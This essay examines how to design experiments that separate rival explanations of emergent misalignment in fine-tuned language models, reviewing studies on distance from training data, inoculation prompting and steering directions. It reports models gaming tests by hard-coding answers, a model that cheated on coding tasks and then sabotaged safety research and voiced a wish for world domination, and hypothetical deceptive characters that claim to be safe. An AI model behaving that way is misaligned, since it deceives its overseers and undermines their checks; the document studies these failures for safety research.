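Once researchers have to fix the characters, distances and directions in advance, the three explanations can contradict each other, but most experiments still won't show it. A researcher who puts more plain questions to the insecure-code model will collect more misaligned answers, and all three explanations allow for those. The following steps are more likely to lead to a *discriminating experiment*, one whose possible results have clearly different probabilities under the rival explanations:

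1. Ban the disputed words and restate the disagreement without them.
2. List the experiments one could run, and write down how probable each explanation makes each result.
3. Fix the auxiliary assumptions before seeing any results.
4. Look first for experiments in which the explanations predict differences in opposite directions.
5. If the predictions differ only in size, calculate which experiment would separate them fastest, and try it on simulated data.

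### Banning the disputed words

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what "go round" means.

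For less obvious cases, Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination". The two sides stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence they still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that agreeing on it would lead them to agree on the original question. People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can usually find such a sentence, such as "he used the knife". People arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may not, in which case their dispute is probably about the word "planet". The method can fail if a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were the only moral word, banning it would make even real moral disputes impossible to state. This is unlikely to be a problem for language models, because people can always describe the prompts and the answers.

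In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives similar advice and adds that one should also ban synonyms and not invent a replacement word. His main example is a tree that falls in a deserted forest. One person says it makes a sound, meaning vibrations in the air, and another says it doesn't, meaning that nobody hears anything, but both expect the same events. A shared word can also hide a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years, but that their predictions would turn out to be quite different if they had to describe them without that term.

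This may already have happened with "persona", which OpenAI uses for a direction in the activations and Marks and colleagues use for a simulated character. Without the disputed words, the three explanations of emergent misalignment come to something like this:

- After training on one kind of answer, the model also gives other kinds of answer that tend to come from the same people in human writing.
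- The further a prompt's activation lies from the average for the training prompts, the less the training changes the answer.
- Removing the part of the activations that lies along one particular direction brings the answers back to roughly what they were before the training.

All three sentences could be true, but any one of them could be false while the others are true. Better wording won't settle a disagreement about whether an innocent reason for the training answers would reduce misbehaviour at the same distance.

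Chalmers suggests splitting the word "persona" with subscripts if both researchers want to keep it. Persona₁ could be a set of traits that go together in human writing, and persona₂ could be movement along a direction. The researchers can then ask whether removing persona₂ removes all of persona₁, which is a question about the model.

### Writing down what each explanation rules out

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing quickly because their researchers regularly listed rival hypotheses and looked for experiments that would exclude some of them. One of his examples is the structure of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. If single and double bonds alternate around the ring, replacing two hydrogen atoms with two different groups should give five distinct compounds. If all the bonds are alike, it should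 give three, which is what chemists found.

Platt also tells a story, possibly invented, about a chemistry professor who explains to a class why a bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student points out that the table shows it is shorter, the professor explains that just as easily. Platt recommends asking what experiment could disprove each explanation.

*The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) objects that Platt never showed that the more successful sciences use his method more often. Experiments also rarely rule out explanations as cleanly as he suggests. August Kekulé, for example, kept the alternating bonds in benzene by proposing that they constantly swap places, which again gives three compounds. A language model can also give a good answer to a prompt on one occasion and a harmful one on the next, so an explanation of its behaviour seldom rules out a result completely.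 It is therefore better to write down how probable each result is under each explanation.

Probabilities also show how to treat an explanation that makes no prediction. Suppose a researcher plans to change the training data and see whether misbehaviour falls by at least half. The chance of this is 90% under one explanation and 10% under another. The third makes no prediction, which we can write as 50%. If all three start out equally probable and misbehaviour does fall by at least half, their probabilities become 60%, 7% and 33%. The third explanation is no more probable than before, so its supporters can say that it is compatible with the result, but they can't count the result as evidence for it.

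Few explanations predict anything alone, as Duhem pointed out, so the probabilities have to come from an explanation together with its auxiliary assumptions. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, describe a strict way to fix these assumptions, in which a researcher estimates each model's adjustable numbers from one experiment and then tests the model's predictions on an experiment with a different design. For the persona explanation, one could estimate the malicious character's share from questions about marriage and use that estimate to predict answers to questions about politics. A test on more questions about marriage would be easier to pass, because almost any explanation that fitted the first batch would also fit the second.

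### Looking for opposite signs

Exact rates of misbehaviour depend on numbers that nobody knows well, such as how often a malicious character would act on its malice. Predictions about which of two rates will be higher depend on those numbers much less. Suppose one prompt asks the insecure-code model to rename the variables in a short program, which is close to the training data but offers little scope for harm. Another asks what to do about an annoying husband, which is further from the training data but offers plenty of scope for harm. The distribution-shift explanation predicts that training will have more effect on the first prompt, while the persona explanation predicts a larger increase in harm on the second. The persona prediction assumes that the malicious character produces a similar share of the answers to both prompts. If coding prompts bring the character out, as Evans suggests,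 the difference could shrink or reverse.

Platt also preferred qualitative tests. He wrote that one can catch a phenomenon in a logical box, which is "coarse but strong", or in a mathematical one, which is "fine-grained but flimsy". A fit to five decimal places excludes many alternatives, but he thought a fit to one or two might be no better than a rule of thumb.

Researchers who study perception search for such tests systematically, using a method that *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* calls "maximum differentiation competition". They look for a pair of stimuli for which one model predicts very different responses and the other predicts the same response. Then they swap the models' roles and search again. For emergent misalignment, a researcher could first look for two prompts that are equally far from the training data but on which a malicious character would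 behave very differently, and then for two on which the character would behave alike but which are at very different distances from the training data. If the answers differ only within the first pair, that favours the persona explanation, and if they differ only within the second, that favours distribution shift. A difference within both pairs would suggest that each explanation is missing something.

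### How much one answer can tell

If two explanations agree about the direction of an effect, it helps to calculate how well an experiment would separate them. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure in 1956, based on Claude Shannon's theory of information. It is the amount by which one expects the experiment to reduce one's uncertainty, given what one believes beforehand. Uncertainty is measurable in bits: a choice between two equally likely explanations has one bit, and certainty has none. For explanations *m* and possible results *y*, the *expected information gain* is

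Σ *P*(*m*) Σ *P*(*y* | *m*) log₂ [*P*(*m* | *y*) / *P*(*m*)],

where the first sum runs over the explanations and the second over the results.

Take two explanations, A and B, that are equally probable at first, and suppose that each predicts how often the model will give a misaligned answer. The table shows how the probability of A changes after one answer:

| Rate predicted by A | Rate predicted by B | A after a misaligned answer | A after an aligned answer | Expected gain |
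|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.037 bits |

If the explanations predict rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the first answer is expected to give 38 times as much information as it would if they predicted 0.6 and 0.5. If A is true, it takes about 6 answers on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 in its favour with the first pair of rates, and about 230 with the second.

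Collecting 230 answers from a language model is easy, but when two predictions are close, a slight error in them can reverse the verdict. Suppose A predicts that 60% of answers will be misaligned, B predicts 50%, and the researcher collects 1,000 answers. If 570 are misaligned, the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1 in favour of A. If 540 are misaligned, they are 66 to 1 in favour of B. A different choice of test questions could easily shift the result by those three percentage points. A shift that small would not change the verdict if the predictions were 80% and 20%.

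The last row of the table shows why the gap between two predictions isn't enough to judge an experiment. The gap is 0.1, as in the first row, but one answer provides five times as much evidence because a misaligned answer would be very surprising under B. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues, 2022) credits Hunter and Reiner with the first recorded rule for choosing such experiments. Their rule was to fit both models to the data so far and run the next experiment where the predictions differed most, which implicitly assumes that measurements are equally noisy everywhere. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) replaced this rule with a Bayesian method that takes the noise into account and can compare more than two models. After each experiment, researchers recalculate which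 conditions will best separate the models in the next one.

### When a rival can adjust

So far each explanation has predicted a definite rate, but many models have *parameters*, numbers that one can adjust to fit the data. An experiment is of little use if the rival can adjust its way out of trouble. In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov introduced a criterion for this problem, called *T-optimality*. It treats one model as true, lets the rival fit the first model's predictions as closely as it can, and looks for the tests on which the best possible fit is still poor. If *f*₁ is the model taken as true, *f*₂ is the rival with parameters θ, and *wᵢ* is the share of tests carried out under conditions *xᵢ*, one chooses the conditions and shares that maximise

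min over θ of Σ *wᵢ* [*f*₁(*xᵢ*) − *f*₂(*xᵢ*, θ)]².

Suppose the distribution-shift explanation predicts that fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 4 − 2*d*, where *d* is the prompt's distance from the training data and runs from 0 to 2. The rival feature-direction explanation predicts the same rise for every prompt, but of unknown size. If every test prompt is at distance 1, a constant rise of 2 fits perfectly and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If half the prompts are at 0.5 and half at 1.5, the distribution-shift explanation predicts rises of 3 and 1, and the best-fitting constant is off by 1 for both groups. If half are at 0 and half at 2, which is the T-optimal design, it is off by 2 for both.

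Mogalle and colleagues note that there is always an optimal design with at most one more test condition than the rival has parameters, so two distances are enough here. But if both explanations are wrong and misbehaviour is highest at medium distances, testing only two distances won't show it. Including some prompts at medium distances makes the design slightly less efficient but can reveal this pattern.

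Another weakness is that the best design can depend heavily on the parameters one assumes for the model taken as true, as *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) points out. For example, if that model predicts a steep drop that levels off and the rival predicts a sloping line, the best place for a middle test depends on how steep the drop is. The original criterion also measures squared differences, which suits measurements with bell-shaped errors better than yes-or-no answers. López-Fidalgo and colleagues extended it to other kinds of error by replacing the squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

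### Choosing each test in the light of the last

Psychologists have used these ideas to choose between theories of forgetting. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and several curves have that shape. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung compared three. If *t* is the time since learning, the proportion of words a person remembers is *a*(*t* + 1)^(−*b*) under the power model, *ae*^(−*bt*) under the exponential model and *a*/(1 + *bt*) under the hyperbolic model. Earlier experiments with more participants and more time points had not settled which model was best.

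In this experiment, students saw six words and then read other words aloud for between 1 and 40 seconds before trying to recall the first six. For each participant, a computer chose three delays with the highest expected information gain, then used the results to update the probabilities of the models. It began with 1, 7 and 12 seconds, over which the power model predicts a much steeper decline in recall than the others. The procedure ran four times, with five participants each time. Two runs favoured the power model, with probabilities of 0.886 and 0.996. The other two were inconclusive, with the exponential model slightly ahead in one (0.525) and the hyperbolic model in the other (0.507). The participants differed a good deal, and choosing the delays well could not remove those differences. Language models differ in a similar way, so repeating a test on several starting models and fine-tuning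 runs should be more useful than collecting thousands of extra answers from one model.

Adaptive methods can also make a mistake worse. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated experiments in which the researcher's initial beliefs didn't match the participants. Adaptive design still estimated parameters better than other methods did. But when the aim was to choose between models, wrong initial beliefs could favour the wrong model, and adaptive design strengthened the error. A model's prediction is an average over the possible values of its parameters, so poor guesses about those values can make the true model predict worse than a false one.

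Choosing experiments by intuition can be risky. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a study by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts to design an economics game that would separate several theories of behaviour. The experts' design cost more and was less informative than one chosen by a computer. However, if a computed design looks strange, it is worth finding out why. According to *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, the cause may be a subtle difference between the theories or a badly specified theory.

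### Testing for mimicry before running the experiment

Sometimes one model fits data well even though the other model generated them. This is called *model mimicry*, and it is often one-sided. For example, a line can match a constant by having a slope of zero, but a constant can't match a sloping line. A line will therefore always fit data on the effect of distance at least as well as a constant, even if distance has no effect.

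*Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2004) introduced a way to allow for this. According to the documentation of *pbcm*, a software package for the method, one generates artificial data from each model, fits both models to every artificial dataset, and records how much better one fits than the other. This gives two distributions of the difference in fit, one for each model's data. One then checks which distribution better matches the difference in fit on the real data. Suppose the line usually fits better by 0 to 4 points when the constant is true, and by 10 to 30 points when the line is true. If the line fits the real data better by 3 points, the constant is the more plausible source, even though it fits worse.

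If the two distributions overlap, someone has to choose a boundary between them. Schultheis and Singhaniya, in *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method*, treat this as a classification problem. One solution is to find the artificial results closest to the real one and choose the model that produced most of them. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, apply cross-fitting to more than two models.

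A researcher can run such simulations before training anything by assuming plausible values for the parameters. If the distributions overlap almost completely, the planned experiment can't tell the explanations apart, and it needs different prompts, more fine-tuning runs or more precise predictions.

### When the right explanation is not on the list

These calculations compare explanations only with each other. Suppose that A predicts misaligned answers 80% of the time and B 20%, and 60 answers out of 100 turn out to be misaligned. The odds in favour of A are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. But if A were true, the expected number would be 80, give or take about 4, so a result of 60 is almost impossible. Both explanations are wrong, and the odds favour A only because B fits even worse. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the winning explanation fits the data well enough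 on its own. Including more explanations, such as eroded safety training, makes it likelier that the right one is among them, but doesn't guarantee it.

The formal methods also need numbers, and nobody has yet derived precise rates from the persona explanation. Until someone does, predicting the direction of an effect and giving rough probabilities is more honest than calculating with invented figures.

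### Four tests and what each explanation predicts

Researchers can use four kinds of test to compare explanations of emergent misalignment. They can vary how far the test prompts are from the training data while keeping the scope for harm similar. They can keep the training answers the same but change the stated reason for them, for instance by having the user ask for insecure code for a security class. They can also remove a direction they chose before fine-tuning, or ask the fine-tuned model about itself, for example whether it is safe to use.

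The table gives each explanation's predictions. A cell marked "None alone" means the explanation predicts nothing without an auxiliary assumption, and the cell then gives one assumption that would produce a prediction. Only four of the twelve cells contain a prediction that needs no auxiliary assumption, and no two of these are in the same row. Any test of one explanation against another therefore also tests at least one auxiliary assumption.

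| Test | Persona explanation | Distribution-shift explanation | Feature-direction explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts at varying distance from the training data | None alone. If the character has the same share of the answers everywhere, distance makes no difference. If familiar prompts bring it out, misbehaviour fades with distance. | Misbehaviour fades with distance. | None alone. If training adds the same vector to every prompt and the vector's effect is linear, the log-odds rise equally at every distance. |
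| Same training answers, different stated intent | An innocent reason reduces misbehaviour on other subjects, because the answers are no longer evidence of malice. | None alone. If the new wording leaves the distances unchanged, misbehaviour stays the same. | None alone. If an innocent reason makes training move the activations less along the direction, misbehaviour falls. |
| Removal of a direction fixed in advance | None alone. If the direction represents the character in every context, all of the character's misbehaviour falls together. | None alone. If each training set has its own direction, removing one chosen beforehand has little effect. | Misbehaviour falls to about the starting model's level on every subject. |
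| Questions to the model about itself | None alone. If the character is candid, it describes itself as harmful. If it is deceptive, it claims to be safe. | The answers change less the further the questions are from the training data. | None alone. If the same direction affects how the model describes itself, steering along it changes the self-description and the misbehaviour together. |

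## Does the misbehaviour fade with distance from the training data?

Only the distribution-shift explanation predicts, without extra assumptions, that emergent misalignment fades as prompts become less like the training data. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test and found that misalignment did fade. They also used this result to argue against the persona explanation, but their argument works against only one version of that explanation.

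### Measuring distance in the starting model

Li and colleagues began with 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Many ordinary prompts leave no room for a harmful answer. To filter these out, the researchers told a small model to be evil, had it answer every prompt, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers GPT-5.4 scored above 50 for evilness on a scale from 0 to 100.

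They measured distance in the starting model, using its activation at the last token of each prompt. If μ is the centre of the training data (the average over its prompts) and *x* is a test prompt's activation, the distance is

1 − (*x*·μ)/(‖*x*‖‖μ‖),

which is 0 if *x* and μ point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. In a toy model with two-number activations and a centre at (2, 0), a prompt at (3, 3) has a distance of 0.29 and a prompt at (0, 3) has a distance of 1. The length of the activation makes no difference, so (30, 30) is also at 0.29.

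The fine-tuned models then answered the 822 prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for evilness. Of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, four used insecure code, four bad medical advice, two risky financial advice and two reckless advice on extreme sports. In all twelve, evilness fell as the prompts got further from the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 after fine-tuning and −0.07 before it.

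The near-zero figure rules out one simple explanation of the trend, that the starting models were already slightly worse on prompts close to the training data and fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a bad answer by the same amount on every prompt. It therefore also counts against the simplest feature-direction explanation, in which training adds one vector with the same effect on every prompt.

### How strong is the trend?

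Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the evilness scores in each group. They appear to have calculated the correlations from these averages, which would make them much stronger than correlations across individual prompts. Suppose distance explains only 5% of the variance in evilness between individual prompts, a correlation of −0.22. Taking the total variance as 1, averaging 20 prompts at about the same distance leaves the explained variance at 0.05 but cuts the unexplained variance from 0.95 to 0.95/20, or 0.0475. Distance then explains 51% of the variance between groups, a correlation of −0.72. So even if the trend is real, distance can be a poor predictor of how a model will answer any one prompt.

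Li and colleagues also show the layer with the best correlation for each model, which makes the result look stronger, although the trend appears in many other layers. The choice of distance matters more. With straight-line distance, the trend reverses for Google's Gemma 3 trained on insecure code. Li and colleagues explain that Gemma's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures length. This is a sensible reason to prefer the angle, but a researcher who had committed to straight-line distance in advance would have had to report a failure for this model.

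GPT-5.4's scores correlated only 0.60 with human scores. This weak agreement is less worrying because random scoring errors would weaken a trend rather than create one.

A more serious problem is that nearby prompts may leave more room for harmful answers. A request for advice leaves a model freer than a request for a translation does, and for the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the centre. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt left for a coherent harmful answer, and found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts with more room. Li and colleagues' filter removes the prompts with no room at all, but the remaining prompts still differ in how much room they leave. The effects of distance and open-endedness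 are therefore hard to separate in eight of the twelve settings. Insecure code shows no such link between the two, so its four settings are better evidence for an effect of distance.

### Related results from other groups

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or a reply yet. The closest experiment is by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They studied models whose misbehaviour had mostly disappeared from ordinary tests, and found that it returned more often under prompts whose activations resembled those from training. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. But they measured activation similarity in the fine-tuned model, so they could not have made the prediction before training. They too chose the layer with the best correlation.

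Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to individual prompts would be. They explained between about 20% and 50% of the variance. Their method combined up to 150 measurements of each activation but did not use distance from the training data, so it could have learned which prompts tend to get harmful answers whatever the training data. In a separate analysis, the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted during fine-tuning. This supports the idea that training affects similar prompts similarly, but prompts whose activations shift similarly may not get equally harmful answers.

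### The same content in another format

The medical, financial and sports datasets consist of requests for advice, while the insecure-code dataset consists of programming tasks. To test whether the format itself matters, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. They also rewrote a dataset in which the assistant expresses odd but harmless tastes, which can also cause emergent misalignment when used for training. In the original, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

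Most test questions for emergent misalignment are conversational, so the distribution-shift explanation predicts that the advice versions will cause more misalignment. Li and colleagues report that they did. The average drop of 52.5% mentioned earlier comes from this experiment.

The persona explanation can make the same prediction. A doctor giving a worried patient false advice is stronger evidence of bad character than a programmer writing a function that contains a false medical rule. In at least one case, the rewriting also changed more than the format. The original insecure code contains an undisclosed flaw, but in the advice version the assistant tells the user that the flaw is fine and that fixing it would be fussy, and this false reassurance is further evidence of bad character.

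The exact size of the drop is uncertain. It comes from the evaluation in the original study of emergent misalignment, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that rates from that evaluation depend on its few questions, the judge and the thresholds. Superficial features of the data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained the apparent finding that a few good examples cured misaligned models almost at once. Code and conversation can easily differ in length too.

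Askin and colleagues provide better evidence that the form of a request matters. They built twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. So a prompt's closeness to the training data seems to depend more on its task than on its subject.

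When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned models on good answers, almost all of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. If the effect of training data fades with distance, good data from a distant task should have reduced misalignment less than good data from a similar one. A defender of the distribution-shift explanation could say that the effects of the original safety training remained and needed only slight reinforcement, but that is an extra assumption.

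### Models told to be evil

Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation by comparing fine-tuning with two other ways of making a model misbehave: telling the starting model to be evil, and showing it eight evil answers in the prompt. They reason that if fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona, all three should produce the same pattern. They used the unfiltered 2,000 prompts because an evil instruction had helped to select the 822. The table shows the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

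| Starting model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

Evil instructions produce four very different results, though their average of −0.08 suggests no trend. When told to be evil, Olmo shows the trend as strongly as it does after fine-tuning, and Gemma shows a strong trend in the opposite direction.

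A model that is trying to be evil will be worst on the prompts that give it the most scope for harm, so we can use the instructed models to measure that scope. For Olmo, nearby prompts seem to offer more scope, which could account for the whole trend after fine-tuning. For Gemma, distant prompts seem to offer more scope, yet the fine-tuned model was worse on nearby ones. Gemma's trend is the table's best evidence that misbehaviour fades with distance, because scope for harm can't explain it. But this case, Gemma trained on insecure code, is also the one where using straight-line distance reverses the result.

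The eight evil answers are a weaker comparison. They answered the general questions from the original study and had nothing to do with code, so there was no reason for their effect to depend on distance from insecure code. A fairer comparison would put narrow examples in the prompt and measure distance from those. This should be possible, because *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 narrow harmful examples in a prompt produced broad misalignment in 1% to 24% of answers, depending on the model and subject.

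In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning more broadly. They strengthened one trait at a time, such as narcissism or cooperation, and measured the side effects on 23 others. The side effects of prompting correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.58. A forecast based only on the average side effects of training other traits did equally well, so the correlation is weaker evidence for a shared persona than it appears. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but point out that it doesn't explain why side effects depend on the method.

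### Characters that depend on the prompt

Li and colleagues' comparison counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model uniformly evil, as if someone had told it to be evil in every conversation. But the persona selection model doesn't depend on that idea, because the malicious character's share in the mixture formula can vary with the prompt.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues suggest something similar with the term "conditional personas" in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The two questions offer about the same scope for harm, so this is close to the ideal test of distance. However, the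 contrast with the safe recipes gave the model a reason to link poison to fish, and ordinary insecure-code training has no such contrast.

The persona explanation predicts Li and colleagues' trend only with Evans's assumption that prompts similar to the training data bring the character out. The trend therefore favours the distribution-shift explanation only over a persona explanation that lacks this assumption. A better test would check whether the character's harmless habits also fade with distance from the training data. If nearby prompts make a boastful, malicious character more likely, boasting should fade along with harmful advice, even if the training answers contain no boasting. The distribution-shift explanation gives no reason to expect this.

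### Where distance fails

Distance from the training data is a poor predictor of misbehaviour when prompts differ in wording but not in meaning. Li and colleagues took the eight questions from the original study, added one or a few random tokens to the end in 200 different ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Depending on the model, average evilness varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question. They also tested 100 paraphrases of the questions. Across three fine-tuned models and both kinds of change, the correlation between distance and evilness was between −0.23 and +0.07.

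These results are also hard to explain in terms of personas, because a few random tokens carry no information about who is answering. Question length may account for some of the variation. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that making the standard test questions longer is enough to change the measured misalignment substantially.

To find the direction that they used instead of distance, Li and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's evilness scores on the 822 prompts and looked for a vector *v* such that

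(*x* − μ)·*v*

was as close as possible to each prompt's score, with an L2 penalty to keep *v* small. Here *x* and μ are the starting model's activations averaged over the answer. In the toy model with its centre at (2, 0), prompts at (3, 3) and (3, −3) are equally far away, so distance can't tell them apart. If *v* is (0, 1), their predicted scores are 3 and −3. On the reworded questions, which played no part in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual evilness was between 0.33 and 0.75.

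This makes the distribution-shift explanation similar to the feature-direction explanation, but the two still make different claims. Li and colleagues' direction describes where a prompt lies in the starting model, while the feature-direction explanation describes how training moves the activations. They used their direction to predict misbehaviour, not to steer it, so it may not cause anything. They also had to run the fine-tuned model on 822 prompts to find the direction, so they lost the main advantage of distance, which is that one can calculate it before training.

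Other researchers combine the vocabularies of distance and direction from the start. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) measures how close the features of the training data lie to features for harmful behaviour, which are themselves directions. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random.

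In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, so their results could be stated equally well without the word. They found that the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject predicts the rate on another subject, and that much the same relationship holds across several models. But when they trained only the last three layers of the network, the same rate of unsafe answers on the training subject came with a lower rate on other subjects. The training data and the starting model were the same in both cases, so each prompt's distance from the training data was also the same. How far misbehaviour spreads must therefore also depend on which part of the network the training changes.

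## Does changing the apparent intent change what the model learns?

On the persona explanation, what the model learns depends mostly on why the assistant gave the training answers. The same insecure code could come from a saboteur or from a helpful programmer whose user asked for it. If a researcher keeps the answers and changes only the implied motive, the persona explanation therefore predicts a large change in what the model learns. The distribution-shift explanation relies on distance from the training data, which doesn't depend on motive, so it predicts a large change only if the new wording changes the distances.

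### The same code for a security class

The original study included a test of this kind as a control. Betley and his co-authors rewrote the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a reason such as teaching a course on secure programming. Training on this educational version of the data produced almost no broad misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with seven training runs of GPT-4.1 and again found almost none on the standard questions.

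Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. So learning to write insecure code isn't enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

The persona explanation predicts this result, but the result doesn't yet refute the distribution-shift explanation. The stated reason is part of the prompt, so it could move the centre of the training data away from the test questions. One could check this without training, by running both sets of prompts through the starting model and comparing their distances from the test questions. If the distances are about equal, distance can't explain why one dataset causes misalignment and the other doesn't.

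### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompts apply the same idea more generally. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out during testing. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (cheating on a task to score well) and odd tastes in art. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on.

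The content of the prompt matters. One successful prompt told the model that it writes code that often contains a subtle error, but is otherwise helpful and honest. An almost identical placebo prompt that left out the error didn't prevent misalignment. The abstract of *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar advantage over placebo prompts in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, where strong inoculation prompts reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

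In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, were much less effective. These experiments measured the trained behaviour itself, so they are weaker evidence about why misbehaviour spreads to other subjects.

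Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the spread in a more realistic setting. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. According to Marks and colleagues, a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculation prompts reduced the emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using them to train Claude.

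### An excuse, or less to learn?

Marks and colleagues think inoculation works because requesting the bad behaviour makes it innocent. But the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't seem to make bad behaviour innocent. Tan and colleagues suggest another mechanism. The prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less to change. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, training on that answer pushes up its log-odds in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose insecure code has a probability of 2% without the prompt and 80% with it. The push then falls from 0.98 to 0.20, and this drop doesn't depend on what the code implies about anyone's motives.

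In a forum discussion of Wichers and colleagues' paper, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project described a similar change of mind. The original theory was that the instruction should match the behaviour, so that the model is only obeying. The revised view was that the prompt makes the model behave *worse* than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a "reward hacking persona". This view still involves a persona, but it no longer depends on the model having the excuse that it was following instructions.

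The two mechanisms predict different results for a prompt that excuses the behaviour without making it more likely, and for one that makes it more likely without excusing it. The evidence so far is mixed. In four of Wichers and colleagues' five comparisons, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, which favours the surprise mechanism. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the small Qwen model cheat before training, but they still gave protection.

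*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the excuse explanation more directly. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents until it said, even under adversarial questioning, that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. If an excuse were enough, this belief should have largely protected the model from emergent misalignment when it then learned to cheat. It did not, whereas inoculation prompts reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never learned to cheat. Someone who favours the excuse explanation could reply that the model had learned to state the belief without using it to interpret its own behaviour.

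The surprise mechanism fits all three explanations. Under the persona explanation, the prompt has already brought out the malicious character, so training need not make that character more likely on other prompts. Under the directions explanation, the prompt may already have moved the activations to where training would otherwise push them. Supporters of distribution shift could measure surprise instead of distance. Li and colleagues list perplexity, a standard measure of surprise, among the alternatives they have not yet investigated.

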